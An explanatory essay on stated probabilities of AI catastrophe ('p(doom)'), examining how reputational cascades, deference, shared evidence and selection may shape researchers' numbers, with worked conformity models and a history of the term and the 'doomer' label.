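# Reputational cascades and stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

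## What reputational cascades and p(doom) are

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. People who work on AI risk call such an estimate p(doom), for "probability of doom". A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

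Someone who states a p(doom) reports a belief and also gives listeners a way to judge which group the speaker belongs to and how seriously the speaker takes the danger. Hubinger did both in his post, which moved from what "we" believe to what he personally thinks. Prompted by the post, Harford (2026) asked in *The problem with P(doom)* what forecasts are for, and counted small talk, attention and reputation among their uses. Giving a percentage can also make someone look like an authority. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that journalists hear "10%" from a head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate, when no field has a record of predicting such an event.

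A reputational cascade is a chain in which people voice a view to gain approval or avoid disapproval, whatever they believe. If stating a p(doom) estimate affects how others regard the speaker, the speaker has a reason to choose the number with them in mind. It is hard to establish whether anything like this shapes the estimates, because many people in the safety community (the researchers, policy staff, funders and writers who work on preventing AI catastrophe) read the same papers and talk to one another, and they might well give similar numbers without social pressure.

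### What the number measures

People who state a p(doom) disagree on what counts as doom. Some mean literal extinction, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

One person's p(doom) can more than double depending on which outcome counts as doom. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies a book on extinction risk, quotes both figures. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* divides the 46 points into 22 for AI takeover, 9 for extinction by other routes, such as a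 more destructive war, and 15 for futures that go permanently wrong in some other way. Takeovers that kill most humans account for only 11 of the 22 points, so on these figures most people survive about half of takeovers but are no longer in charge. Christiano could honestly have given 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% if asked only for his p(doom).

Time horizons vary just as much. Hubinger's figure covers one decade. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, has given 10% to 20%, and The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports that range as covering three decades. If we crudely assume a constant yearly risk, Hinton's range comes to roughly 3.5% to 7% per decade, so Hubinger's estimate is clearly higher, although the two sound alike. Christiano's period begins only when someone builds the powerful AI. Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation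 company Stability AI, gave 50% over "an undefined time period".

Time horizons also change when people repeat estimates. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later calls it the chance that AI destroys us by 2030, which shortens the horizon from ten years to about four.

Harford credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock with the usual remedy for vague forecasts, which is to set a measurable outcome and a deadline, then wait. If the outcome is extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecast. Someone who adjusts their p(doom) to please an audience won't be found out within days, as a weather forecaster would be, so social influence has more room to affect these estimates than it does most forecasts.

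### How a cascade works

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gives the standard account of such influence. Its main cases are American safety scares, above all Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a chemical waste dump.

Kuran and Sunstein start from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. The more often people hear that something is dangerous, the more plausible the danger seems, and the more people repeat the claim. They call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade and attribute it to two motives.

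One is the wish to know the truth. In an informational cascade, people adopt a view because they take others' statements as evidence. Suppose Ames appears to believe that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but gives weight to Ames's opinion and comes to agree. Cotton would otherwise have laughed at the idea but takes it seriously because two people now hold it. Douglas accepts it without further thought, and Entin reasons that four friends cannot all be wrong. Such a cascade needs people who have little reliable information of their own and who differ in how readily they are swayed, since otherwise everyone would shift at once instead of one after another. The resulting consensus can be wide but fragile, because it rests on so little evidence. Neill (2005), in *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations*, points out that once the cascade is running, people's choices carry no new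 information about what they privately know. The five believers therefore don't provide five independent judgments of the danger, since the other four relied directly or indirectly on Ames.

The other motive is social standing. Kuran and Sunstein describe approval as a "subsidy" on the favoured opinion and disapproval as a "tax" on the rest. The tax can be quite small. When nearly everyone thinks a place is deadly, doubters have to argue their case at length while people who agree need not explain why, so some doubters go along just to be left alone. Powerful people exert more pressure because they have more favours to give or withhold. Some people shade their views to avoid criticism that nobody has yet made, which Kuran and Sunstein call reputational insurance. As more people join in, the pressure grows and draws in others who care about their standing, until no such people are left.

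These two processes reinforce each other. Suppose A and B say that Love Canal is dangerously contaminated. C is unconvinced but agrees aloud to avoid looking stupid or callous. D hears all three, takes C's statement as evidence, and becomes sincerely worried, which would not have happened if D had known C's real opinion. As fewer people voice doubts, the remaining doubters hear less agreement and begin to wonder what they have missed. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the doubts people once kept quiet about eventually disappear.

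A belief spread by a cascade can still be true. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that campaigns that set off cascades can alert the public to a real problem it has ignored, and that the private judgements of people in a small, closed community may be more accurate than those of outsiders. A cascade can also lead most people to dismiss a grave risk.

A reputational cascade doesn't have to bring everyone to the same opinion. Neill distinguishes strong cascades, which include nearly everyone, from weak ones, in which each person weighs a private preference against the size of the apparent majority. Weak cascades tend to stop before everyone has joined. A group whose members state a range of probabilities may therefore still be under reputational pressure. Estimating how far that pressure can move the group's average requires numerical models.

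### Falsification and pluralistic ignorance

To apply this to p(doom), we can distinguish three kinds of estimate. A private estimate is the probability a person would give if nobody could ever link it to them. A stated estimate is the one they give to a particular audience, and an attributed estimate is a stated estimate published under their name.

Falsification is Kuran's term for misreporting one's preferences or beliefs because of social pressure. An official falsifies a preference by publicly backing a plan to relocate residents while privately thinking it ludicrous, and falsifies knowledge by endorsing a report of grave contamination while knowing of data that undermine it. An insincere p(doom) is knowledge falsification, because a p(doom) is a claim about how likely something is. Publicly supporting a ban on advanced AI while privately opposing it would be preference falsification.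 A person might do only one of these, for example by giving a sincere 15% but lying about what governments should do.

Kuran and Sunstein use the word without blame and treat it as a matter of degree, which includes suppressing a doubt or exaggerating a mild worry. The mild forms are especially easy with p(doom), where private and stated estimates can differ without anyone lying. In 2023 Jan Leike, who now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with an interviewer whose own guess was between 10% and 90%. Someone with a range that wide can say 15% to one audience and 60% to another without feeling dishonest. So can someone who switches between the probability of extinction and that of disempowerment without saying so.

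Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most other members believe. A reputational cascade can produce it. For example, most people in a research group might privately put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% but say 20% because they think their colleagues believe 20%. Their answers then reinforce the same mistake in their colleagues. In Neill's everyday example, people drink Pepsi because they see others drinking it and infer that everyone prefers it, but those others are drinking it for the same reason.

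Philosophers disagree about whether pluralistic ignorance requires a failure of reasoning. Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen, in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance*, ask whether it could arise among perfectly rational agents. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2018) argues that people in the standard cases are irrational because they believe their attitudes differ from everyone else's even though they all behave the same way in public. In Neill's model, people reason sensibly but reach false conclusions because what they see is misleading. If Neill is right, a community that prides itself on careful reasoning may find that such reasoning protects it less than it hoped.

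### Four explanations for similar numbers

Suppose the members of a group give similar estimates. Pressure is one possible reason, and three others compete with it.

Shared evidence means that members have seen the same experiments and arguments and have drawn similar conclusions from them.

Deference means that people adjust their real beliefs towards those of others whose judgement they trust, which is the informational motive. In the talk *Will AI end everything?*, Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, asked the audience to form their own guess before mixing in what anyone else thinks. In 2024 Hinton said that he put the risk above 50%, but that a figure of 10% to 20% took account of the opinions of everybody he knew. That sounds like deference, but he also said that his reason for not giving the higher figure was that other people think the risk is lower, and a person giving in to pressure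 might say the same.

Reputational pressure changes what people say and, at least to begin with, leaves their private estimates alone.

Selection happens when people join, stay in or speak for a group because they already hold its views, which can make the group look uniform without anyone changing their mind.

The four explanations predict different things when circumstances change.

| Explanation | Answers become anonymous | A new person joins | A prominent member states a number |
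|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | No change | The newcomer's estimate drifts towards the group's as they work through the material, even if they never hear a colleague's number | Little happens unless new facts or arguments come with it |
| Deference | No change | Private and stated estimates both move once the newcomer learns what colleagues think | Private estimates move towards the speaker's, most among people who trust the speaker's judgement |
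| Reputational pressure | Estimates move away from the group's norm | The stated estimate moves quickly; the private one lags or stays put | Attributed estimates move and anonymous ones do not |
| Selection | No change, provided the same people answer | The newcomer arrives with a number close to the group's | Existing members keep their estimates, but different people join or leave over the following months |

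Anonymity is the most useful of these tests for detecting pressure, but it doesn't help tell the other three explanations apart. It can also miss pressure that has lasted for years. If Kuran and Sunstein are right that unspoken doubts eventually disappear, such pressure will have changed private estimates, and anonymous answers will match public ones. A gap between the two is therefore good evidence of current pressure, but if there is no gap, we learn little about how the group came to its view.

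Statements by prominent people are harder to interpret than the table suggests, because they can reduce reputational pressure as well as increase it. If a respected figure is the first to publish a high number, others who privately held one may feel safe to follow. Attributed estimates would then jump towards the existing anonymous estimates. If people were instead deferring to the figure, their anonymous estimates would rise too, so distinguishing the two explanations requires anonymous answers from before and after the statement.

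Newcomers rarely fit neatly into one row. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed in 2026 to advise a new institute for AI safety, although he was less worried about extinction than its founder. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he knew many very intelligent people disagreed with him, which is a reason to defer. He then read the arguments, which is how shared evidence spreads. He had also picked up the local norm, writing that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position "in some circles". Simple selection does not describe him well, because he agreed to advise the institute before he agreed with its founder about the risk.

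### Which way pressure pushes

Reputational pressure can raise or lower the estimates people state, depending on what their audience approves of, and people who work on AI risk have several audiences. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who misrepresents their own view of a toxic spill twice, first playing it down to sceptical advisers and then exaggerating it to reporters who want a story.

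Among people who are already worried about AI, giving a low number can hurt a person's reputation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the probability of doom at 70% in 2023 and called people who think it is less than about 20% "very unreasonable". He may well have been right about the risk, but a junior colleague who thought it was 5% would have had reason to hesitate before saying so.

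Stating a high probability of catastrophe to sceptical outsiders can damage a person's reputation. Kuran and Sunstein, using global warming as their example, describe how people who believe a problem is serious may hide their views when the public treats such believers as fanatics. A comment under the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* alleges something similar about AI. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours publicly estimated the risk of a severe, perhaps existential catastrophe from machine intelligence at between 1% and 10% over a century. According to the commenter, more than 80% of specialists put it above 10%. The claim is hard to check because it relies on private correspondence with researchers, but it illustrates how such pressure would push public estimates below private ones.

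An average can also conceal pressure in both directions. If some members of a group round up for their colleagues while others round down for the press, the mean stated estimate may be close to the mean private one even though few individuals are being candid. This depends on keeping the audiences apart, and a public post reaches both. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders increasingly hear it as a safety alarm. A researcher who has been giving the two audiences different numbers has to choose one before posting.

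## A worked example of how pressure changes stated estimates

Suppose five researchers privately put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, for a mean of 27%. These numbers are invented, as are the rules the five follow when they speak, but they help distinguish pressures that shift a group's average from pressures that only narrow its range.

### Meeting the group halfway

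Assume that each person wants to be honest but dislikes standing apart, and so states the average of their own view and the group's stated mean. If x is someone's private estimate, s their stated estimate and m the mean of all five statements, then

s = (x + m) / 2

The statements depend on m and m depends on the statements, so we need the value of m that fits both. Averaging the equation over all five people gives m = (27 + m) / 2. Doubling both sides gives 2m = 27 + m, so m = 27. Substituting this value into the equation gives each person's statement.

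| Private estimate (%) | Calculation | Stated estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (5 + 27) / 2 | 16 |
| 10 | (10 + 27) / 2 | 18.5 |
| 20 | (20 + 27) / 2 | 23.5 |
| 40 | (40 + 27) / 2 | 33.5 |
| 60 | (60 + 27) / 2 | 43.5 |

The range has halved, from 55 points to 27.5, and the mean is still 27%. The three lowest estimates rise by a total of 23 points, and the two highest fall by the same total. A stronger pull wouldn't change the mean either. If everyone gave the group's mean a weight of 80%, their stated estimates would span only 11 points but still average 27%.

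This is a small version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology, in which each person has a fixed internal opinion and an expressed one. *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren, 2012) shows that averaging is the best choice for someone who faces one penalty for departing from their own opinion and another for disagreeing with their neighbours, if each penalty grows with the square of the distance. *Fast Evaluation for Relevant Quantities of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) generalizes the result above, showing that expressed opinions add up to the same total as internal ones, even though individuals may say something other than what they think.

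The result fails if influence runs only one way. Bindel and colleagues describe a network in which everyone listens to a single leader who listens to nobody. If the leader is the person at 60%, the other four say 32.5%, 35%, 40% and 50%, and the mean rises to 43.5%. If the leader also moves halfway toward the estimate stated by one follower, the person at 5%, the leader's stated estimate falls to about 42% and the mean to 32.5%.

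It also fails if some people conform more than others. Suppose the three people with the lowest estimates say what they think and only the two with the highest meet the group halfway. The mean then falls to about 21%. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which tests its theory on stock analysts, argues that people with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own information more and have less to fear from being wrong. If the same holds in AI safety, the average will move towards what the best-known researchers privately believe. Whether that is bad depends on how much they know. *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity* (Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner, 2014) finds that a group can become more accurate when people conform, provided the conformists are those with more influence than the quality of their information warrants.

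### Speaking in turn

The five now speak one at a time. The first speaker has nobody to conform to and gives their private estimate. Each later speaker states the average of their private estimate and the mean of the estimates stated so far. For example, if the person with the lowest estimate goes first, the third speaker has heard 5% and 7.5%, and so averages their private estimate with 6.25%.

| Turn | Lowest first (%) | Highest first (%) |
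|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60 |
| 2 | (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5 | (40 + 60) / 2 = 50 |
| 3 | (20 + 6.25) / 2 = 13.1 | (20 + 55) / 2 = 37.5 |
| 4 | (40 + 8.5) / 2 = 24.3 | (10 + 49.2) / 2 = 29.6 |
| 5 | (60 + 12.5) / 2 = 36.2 | (5 + 44.3) / 2 = 24.6 |
| Mean of statements | 17.2 | 40.3 |

So the same people with the same private views can produce an average of 17% or 40%. The first speaker's private estimate makes up 49% of the final mean and the last speaker's only 10%, because everyone who follows the first speaker passes on some of that person's number. If we averaged the results over every possible speaking order, we would get back to 27%. Order can therefore matter a great deal in any single discussion, but over many discussions it causes a bias only if people with high estimates, or people with low ones, tend to speak first.

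A listener who knew the rule could undo the effect by working out that a second speaker who says 7.5% after hearing 5% privately thinks 10%. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) shows that rational people who can express their beliefs on a fine scale, as percentages allow, eventually converge on the truth. Naive listeners treat each statement as independent evidence, so they count the first speaker's evidence twice by the third turn and four times by the fourth. In simulations of the paper's main example, naive groups became fully confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time. Researchers who hear a colleague's p(doom) are probably closer to the naive case, if only because they don't know how far the colleague has already moved towards other people's estimates.

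### A penalty for sounding alarmist

So far, the five people who all take account of the whole group's mean have disliked being too high exactly as much as being too low. Now suppose critics mock anyone who says more than 25%, and mock them harder the higher they go. This would be just enough to make each person who would otherwise exceed 25% lower their stated estimate by 5 percentage points.

Only the two people with the highest estimates do so. Together they subtract 10 points, or 2 points per member of the group, so the equation for the mean becomes m = (27 + m) / 2 − 2. Doubling both sides gives 2m = 27 + m − 4, so m = 23. The five now say 14%, 16.5%, 21.5%, 26.5% and 36.5%.

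The mean fell by 4 points. The penalty directly caused 2 points of that fall, and the other 2 came from people adjusting their stated estimates to the lower mean, including the three whom nobody was criticising. A penalty for sounding complacent would raise the mean by the same process.

### Deciding whether to speak

Pressure can also keep people who have a p(doom) from publishing it. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, analyses such yes-or-no decisions, with joining a riot as the main example. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. Thresholds reflect what a person risks by acting as well as their opinions. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for going on strike than teachers with it. A junior researcher might likewise wait longer to publish an estimate than an equally worried senior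 one.

Suppose ten researchers all privately put the probability of AI catastrophe at 20%, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of the others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one researcher at each. The researcher with threshold 0 states the estimate first, which is enough for the researcher with threshold 1 to do the same. Those two statements are enough for the researcher with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

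If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still publishes, but nobody follows because all the others are waiting for at least two statements. One researcher speaks instead of ten, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6 and everyone still puts the probability at 20%.

Granovetter imagines how newspapers would report on two almost identical crowds of 100 people. One report would describe a crowd of radicals rioting, and the other a lone troublemaker breaking a window while solid citizens looked on. It is therefore risky to infer what people want or believe from what their group does. A run of disclosures, such as those by Anthropic researchers in September 2026, might begin because one person decided to speak, without anyone having become more worried.

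Chance also affects the outcome. Granovetter considers random crowds of 100 drawn from a city in which thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. More than half of these crowds would produce no rioters or only one. By the same reasoning, researchers at one AI company might speak freely while those at another with a similar mix of people stay silent.

Nobody in this model lies, but published estimates can still mislead if thresholds are related to beliefs. If the only researcher willing to speak first puts the probability at 60%, the average published estimate is 60%, whatever the other nine think.

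The difference between one speaker and ten also depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) find that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make such groups less sensitive to small differences in membership. In the example, two people now have a threshold of 2. If either of them publishes on a whim, the other follows, and then the remaining seven do too.

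### The same numbers from deference

The stated estimates in the averaging example would be the same whatever people's reasons for averaging. Suppose the five aren't worried about their reputations, but respect one another's judgement and give it half the weight. They would again say 16%, 18.5%, 23.5%, 33.5% and 43.5%, but these would now be their sincere estimates.

People can have either motive in the same situation. Buechel and colleagues cite Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people misstated the length of a line after hearing the experimenter's collaborators give the same wrong answer. Some participants said afterwards that the group had convinced them, while others had known the answer was wrong but felt uncomfortable disagreeing. Later experiments found a weaker effect when people did not have to answer publicly, which suggests that pressure accounted for some of the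 agreement.

Watching the group for longer helps only a little in telling deference from pressure. If people deferred naively, they would average again after each round, and the range would keep halving until everyone said about 27%. If they were only giving in to pressure, their stated estimates would stay between 16% and 43.5%, because their private views would not change. But sensible people who defer would also stop changing their estimates after one round, since colleagues who repeat themselves provide no new evidence, so a lasting spread is compatible with both explanations.

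Economists have found the same difficulty in financial markets. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that managers who care about their reputation in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know. In a comment on that paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) compare such managers with investors who want only to make money and who learn by watching earlier investors. Although their incentives are completely different, the two groups can make exactly the same choices in one simple case, in which each person gets an independent signal that is either good or bad. Neill similarly says that reputational and informational cascades are mathematically identical if people always follow the apparent majority, however small.

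Scharfstein and Stein thought that reputational herding required able managers to make correlated mistakes, for example because they relied on similar information. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this isn't necessary, although correlation makes herding stronger. Shared reading could therefore strengthen any reputational herding among safety researchers, but it could also lead them to agree for reasons unrelated to reputation.

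### Where real researchers differ

The averaging model assumes that people know what the group says on average. If all five wrongly believed the mean was 50%, their first statements would average (27 + 50) / 2 = 38.5%. After they heard those, their next statements would average 32.75%, and further rounds would move the average towards 27%. Pluralistic ignorance corrects itself in this model, but only because everyone hears everyone else. A researcher who mainly hears the few colleagues who post their estimates could stay mistaken for years.

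The result also depends on the scale people use. Under the halfway rule, someone who privately thinks 0.1% would say about 13.5% in a group whose mean was 27%, which is implausible. People may instead think in proportions, so that going from 1% to 2% feels like the same step as going from 10% to about 18%, because both roughly double the odds. If each of the five moved halfway to the group's mean on that scale (the logarithm of the odds), they would say roughly 11%, 15%, 21%, 30% and 39%. These average 23%, the same mean that the penalty for alarmism produced, even though there is no such penalty here. A gap between the private and stated means is therefore weak evidence about the direction of pressure unless we also know how people adjust their numbers.

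Some people prefer to stand out, and Kuran and Sunstein observe that someone admired by a dissident group can even find general disapproval rewarding. Buechel and colleagues' model lets such people exaggerate their differences from the group. Suppose the person at 60% states a number above their own view by half the gap between that view and the group's mean, while the other four conform as before. The contrarian then says about 72%, and the group's mean rises from 27% to about 36%.

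In the investment models, employers eventually see whether a manager's investment made money and revise their opinion of the manager. A p(doom) has no such result, so any reputation a researcher gains from it depends on what colleagues think of the number now.

The model in Bernheim's *A Theory of Conformity* (1994) may be closer to the researchers' position. In it, people care about status, which depends on what others infer about their character from their actions. Nobody conforms when status matters little, but when it matters enough, many people with different preferences adopt one rigid standard instead of each moving partway toward it. Applied to p(doom), this would produce a cluster of people at a single respectable number, with a few outliers who cared too little about status to join them. Bernheim also suggests that the same forces could explain why separate subcultures develop,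 each with its own norm.

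## How p(doom) became a mark of group membership

### From forum comment to headline

Tim Tyler, a programmer, seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. In a 2010 comment, Tyler used the term again to argue that an organisation seeking donations to help it save the world is a poor place to ask how likely doom is. Tyler was criticising the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warned early about AI. Readers voted the 2010 comment down to minus four, though they may have objected to its tone more than its argument.

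The term then seems to have disappeared until late 2021, when the safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a series of published discussions with MIRI. Meanwhile, people kept stating probabilities, often defining what they were estimating. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such estimates, lists Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a 10% chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2120. It also lists a 2021 estimate by Nate Soares of MIRI, who gave a 77% chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from "advanced, planning, strategic AI".

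Many people credit the term p(doom) to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, but he dislikes it. The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (2025) reproduces his complaint that, after he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates at parties for the arrival of advanced AI, they started trading p(doom) instead. One respondent told him this was partly his own fault, because his essay *Death with Dignity* described humanity's chances as remote odds. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about improving the odds and never gave an absolute number.

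Journalists took up the subject in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. On 3 May Fortune (2023) covered a former OpenAI safety researcher's warning and a survey in which 36% of researchers said that entrusting important decisions to advanced AI could lead to "nuclear-level catastrophe". A British newspaper's headline that day gave Paul Christiano's estimate as a 50% chance of "doom", although he had published a much more detailed breakdown six days earlier. By December the New York Times was calling p(doom) Silicon Valley's grim new metric.

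After that the term spread well beyond AI. In 2024 an Australian rock band named its record label p(doom). In *Ryan Meservey's Shortform*, Meservey, a tax lawyer new to LessWrong, describes asking a stranger for his p(doom) while they waited for a train to pass. The stranger said "very low" and turned out to be Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior AI scientists. According to Axios, millions of people had discovered the debate by September 2026.

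### What listeners infer from a number

A number near zero suggests that the speaker rejects the whole idea of AI escaping human control. In April 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the probability below 0.01% and below the chance of an asteroid wiping us out. Sceptics are likely to find this sensible, while worried listeners may conclude that he hasn't engaged with the arguments.

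Someone who says 10% to 20% sounds concerned but not necessarily opposed to building AI. The podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman gave about 10% in June 2025, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that figure and Elon Musk's "as high as 20%". *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) observes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all mentioned figures of roughly 10% to 25% and kept developing AI.

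People tend to take a p(doom) above 90% as a demand to stop. In 2025 Arc reported that Yudkowsky put the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares put them "above 95 percent", and that both wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research. Soares's earlier estimate of 77% was for a particular kind of AI and only covered the period up to 2070, so the higher figure needn't mean that he had become more worried.

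These inferences are often wrong. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, but his p(doom) is only 40%. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* attributes the remaining 60% largely to "we can pause". A listener who went by the number alone would think him more relaxed than Christiano. Other people give a low number because they assume humanity will see the danger and slow down, but the number makes them sound as if they think caution is unnecessary. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the same ambiguity in high numbers, which may come from someone who believes the world can't prevent a catastrophe or from someone who believes it can but won't.

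### The shibboleth argument

In January 2024 a critic who was also worried about AI urged others who shared the worry to stop using the term "p(doom)". The critic called it a shibboleth, a word that shows who belongs to a group. Many people inside the group had started using a high p(doom) to show membership or to start a conversation, which made it harder to discuss the actual probability honestly. They also celebrated when anyone powerful used the term. Outsiders found it easy to mock because most people find both explicit probabilities and the claim about AI odd. Campaigners against nuclear war and climate change had alarmed the public without putting a percentage at the centre of their case.

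The critic admitted that this was speculation, informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter. The closest the critic came to an example of someone being punished for a low p(doom) was a half-remembered joke about losing access to the "cuddle pile" of effective altruists, members of a charitable movement that overlaps with the safety community. The critic could no longer find the joke.

One commenter replied that the belief marks group membership much more strongly than the word does, because anyone who says that AI may well kill everybody will sound like a member of the group, however they phrase it. The critic disagreed, arguing that people react to familiar phrases more than to ideas. The critic's example was that many people who recoil from the word "eugenics" will listen to a case for embryo selection.

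The same commenter also doubted that people can discuss risk without probabilities. The critic had suggested telling a general audience that AI is risky. But a listener could reply that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, and it is hard to answer that without saying how likely the bad outcome is. The critic responded that in such a conversation the other person would at least have been the one to bring up probability. This seems a fair point about tactics, but in making it the critic concedes that the number is sometimes necessary.

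Asking for a number may also bring out beliefs that people normally keep to themselves. One reluctant defender of the question described safety researchers who are cheerful and never mention the danger, so people take them for optimists, although some think we are probably doomed. They say "high" when asked how big the risk is, as a climate scientist might about climate change, but usually reveal what they think when asked for a p(doom). If that is common, asking for a p(doom) reduces pluralistic ignorance, even if it also gives people a new way to show off.

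A stated p(doom) may be useful even if it is imprecise. An interviewer who regularly asks guests for theirs reported that more than a third rejected the range from 10% to 90%, either because they thought the probability was tiny or because they objected to assigning one. Knowing whether a guest accepted that range helped to explain the guest's views on policy.

Yudkowsky accepts that p(doom) has a social role but compares it to a "weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* found that question hard to interpret because he hadn't specified whose policy it was or how much remaining risk would count as prevention. One commenter thought it would be crazy to discuss AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined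 to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he had little confidence in his answer and thought the custom of asking made such numbers seem more important than they are.

Another commenter complained that people with high numbers advise one another to ignore people with low ones, and vice versa, and called this "evaporative cooling" in both directions. The phrase compares a group that loses its dissenters to a liquid that cools as its fastest molecules escape. If the commenter is right, this is a form of selection.

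### Reporting what changed

Some critics would keep using probabilities but talk less about the overall probability of catastrophe. When researchers publish a new result about AI misbehavior, people often ask whether p(doom) has gone up or down. These critics argue that gossip can carry little information, so people pass on only the direction of the change, which soon becomes part of their identities. The critics would rather hear what the result implies about how AI systems work or which safety methods might help.

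Updates are also worth reporting because people can agree about new evidence and still state very different probabilities. Suppose someone gives odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct, learns of a promising safety technique, and revises the odds to 9 to 1. Their p(doom) has fallen only from 99% to 90%, which still sounds hopeless. But the odds have fallen by a factor of 11, so this person regards the technique as strong evidence that things will go well. Someone who started at 50% and gave the technique the same weight would now be at about 8%. The two are 82 points apart, which would place them in opposite camps despite their agreement about the technique.

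Defenders of p(doom) reply that the total probability affects what people should do, just as a chess player in a losing position takes more risks and tries to complicate the game. One commenter said they would act very differently if their p(doom) were below 20%, because other problems would then matter more.

### The label "doomer"

People who state high probabilities are also called "doomers". The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls p(doom) "pseudo-scientific" and Yudkowsky one of the most prominent doomers. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* mocks doomers by saying how convenient it is to have "no evidence and no nuance".

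One objection to the label "doomer" is that it turns a conclusion someone has drawn from the evidence into a fact about what kind of person they are. That makes the conclusion harder to revise and encourages people to sort themselves into tribes. Outsiders also use the word more than the people it describes, and it resembles "boomer", which is often an insult. People also disagree about what it means. One opponent of the label had taken it to mean someone with a p(doom) above roughly 80%, but heard various other definitions after asking a few people at a party. The label also conflates how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is with what they want governments to do about it. Suggested replacements include "AI pessimist" and the longer "people who assign 80% or more to doom". However, groups sometimes adopt an insult and make it harmless, and this may happen with "doomer".

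For now, the label works like the "tax" that Kuran and Sunstein describe, because it gives a researcher who privately puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 85% a reason to tell journalists a lower number.

### How listed numbers travel

Published lists leave out much of what people said when they gave their estimates. PauseAI ranks named people alongside hazards such as Russian roulette and BASE jumping every week for a year. It warns that definitions differ and that many people give no time horizon, then invites readers to join the campaign. Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, a French ranking, has many of the same entries, with the same notes in translation. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* refers readers to PauseAI for compiled references. The same number on all three pages is therefore not three separate pieces of evidence.

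Growiec and Prettner took estimates from PauseAI's list into economics. They break p(doom) into the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing (p₃), and that an AI whose goals start out aligned cannot correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The total is then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

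If all four components are 0.5, the two terms are 0.125 and 0.0625, which add up to about 19%. The economists call this scenario "Radically Agnostic" and compare it with the 20% given by Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. They say that the four components are their own illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to the people named.

Even so, the match is less close than it looks. Bengio's 2023 figure included the possibility that humans would turn AI against humanity, whereas Growiec and Prettner's formula covers only AI takeover and, as they acknowledge, leaves out deliberate misuse. They list Hinton at 50% but omit the lower figure he gives after taking other people's opinions into account. They put LeCun at "a confident 0%" in the text and at less than 0.01% in the table. They refer to the experts' "private p(doom) guesstimates", although all the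 estimates are attributed. These discrepancies don't undermine the paper's main conclusion, that the world should spend far more on AI safety, because Growiec and Prettner find that it holds even if the risk is low.

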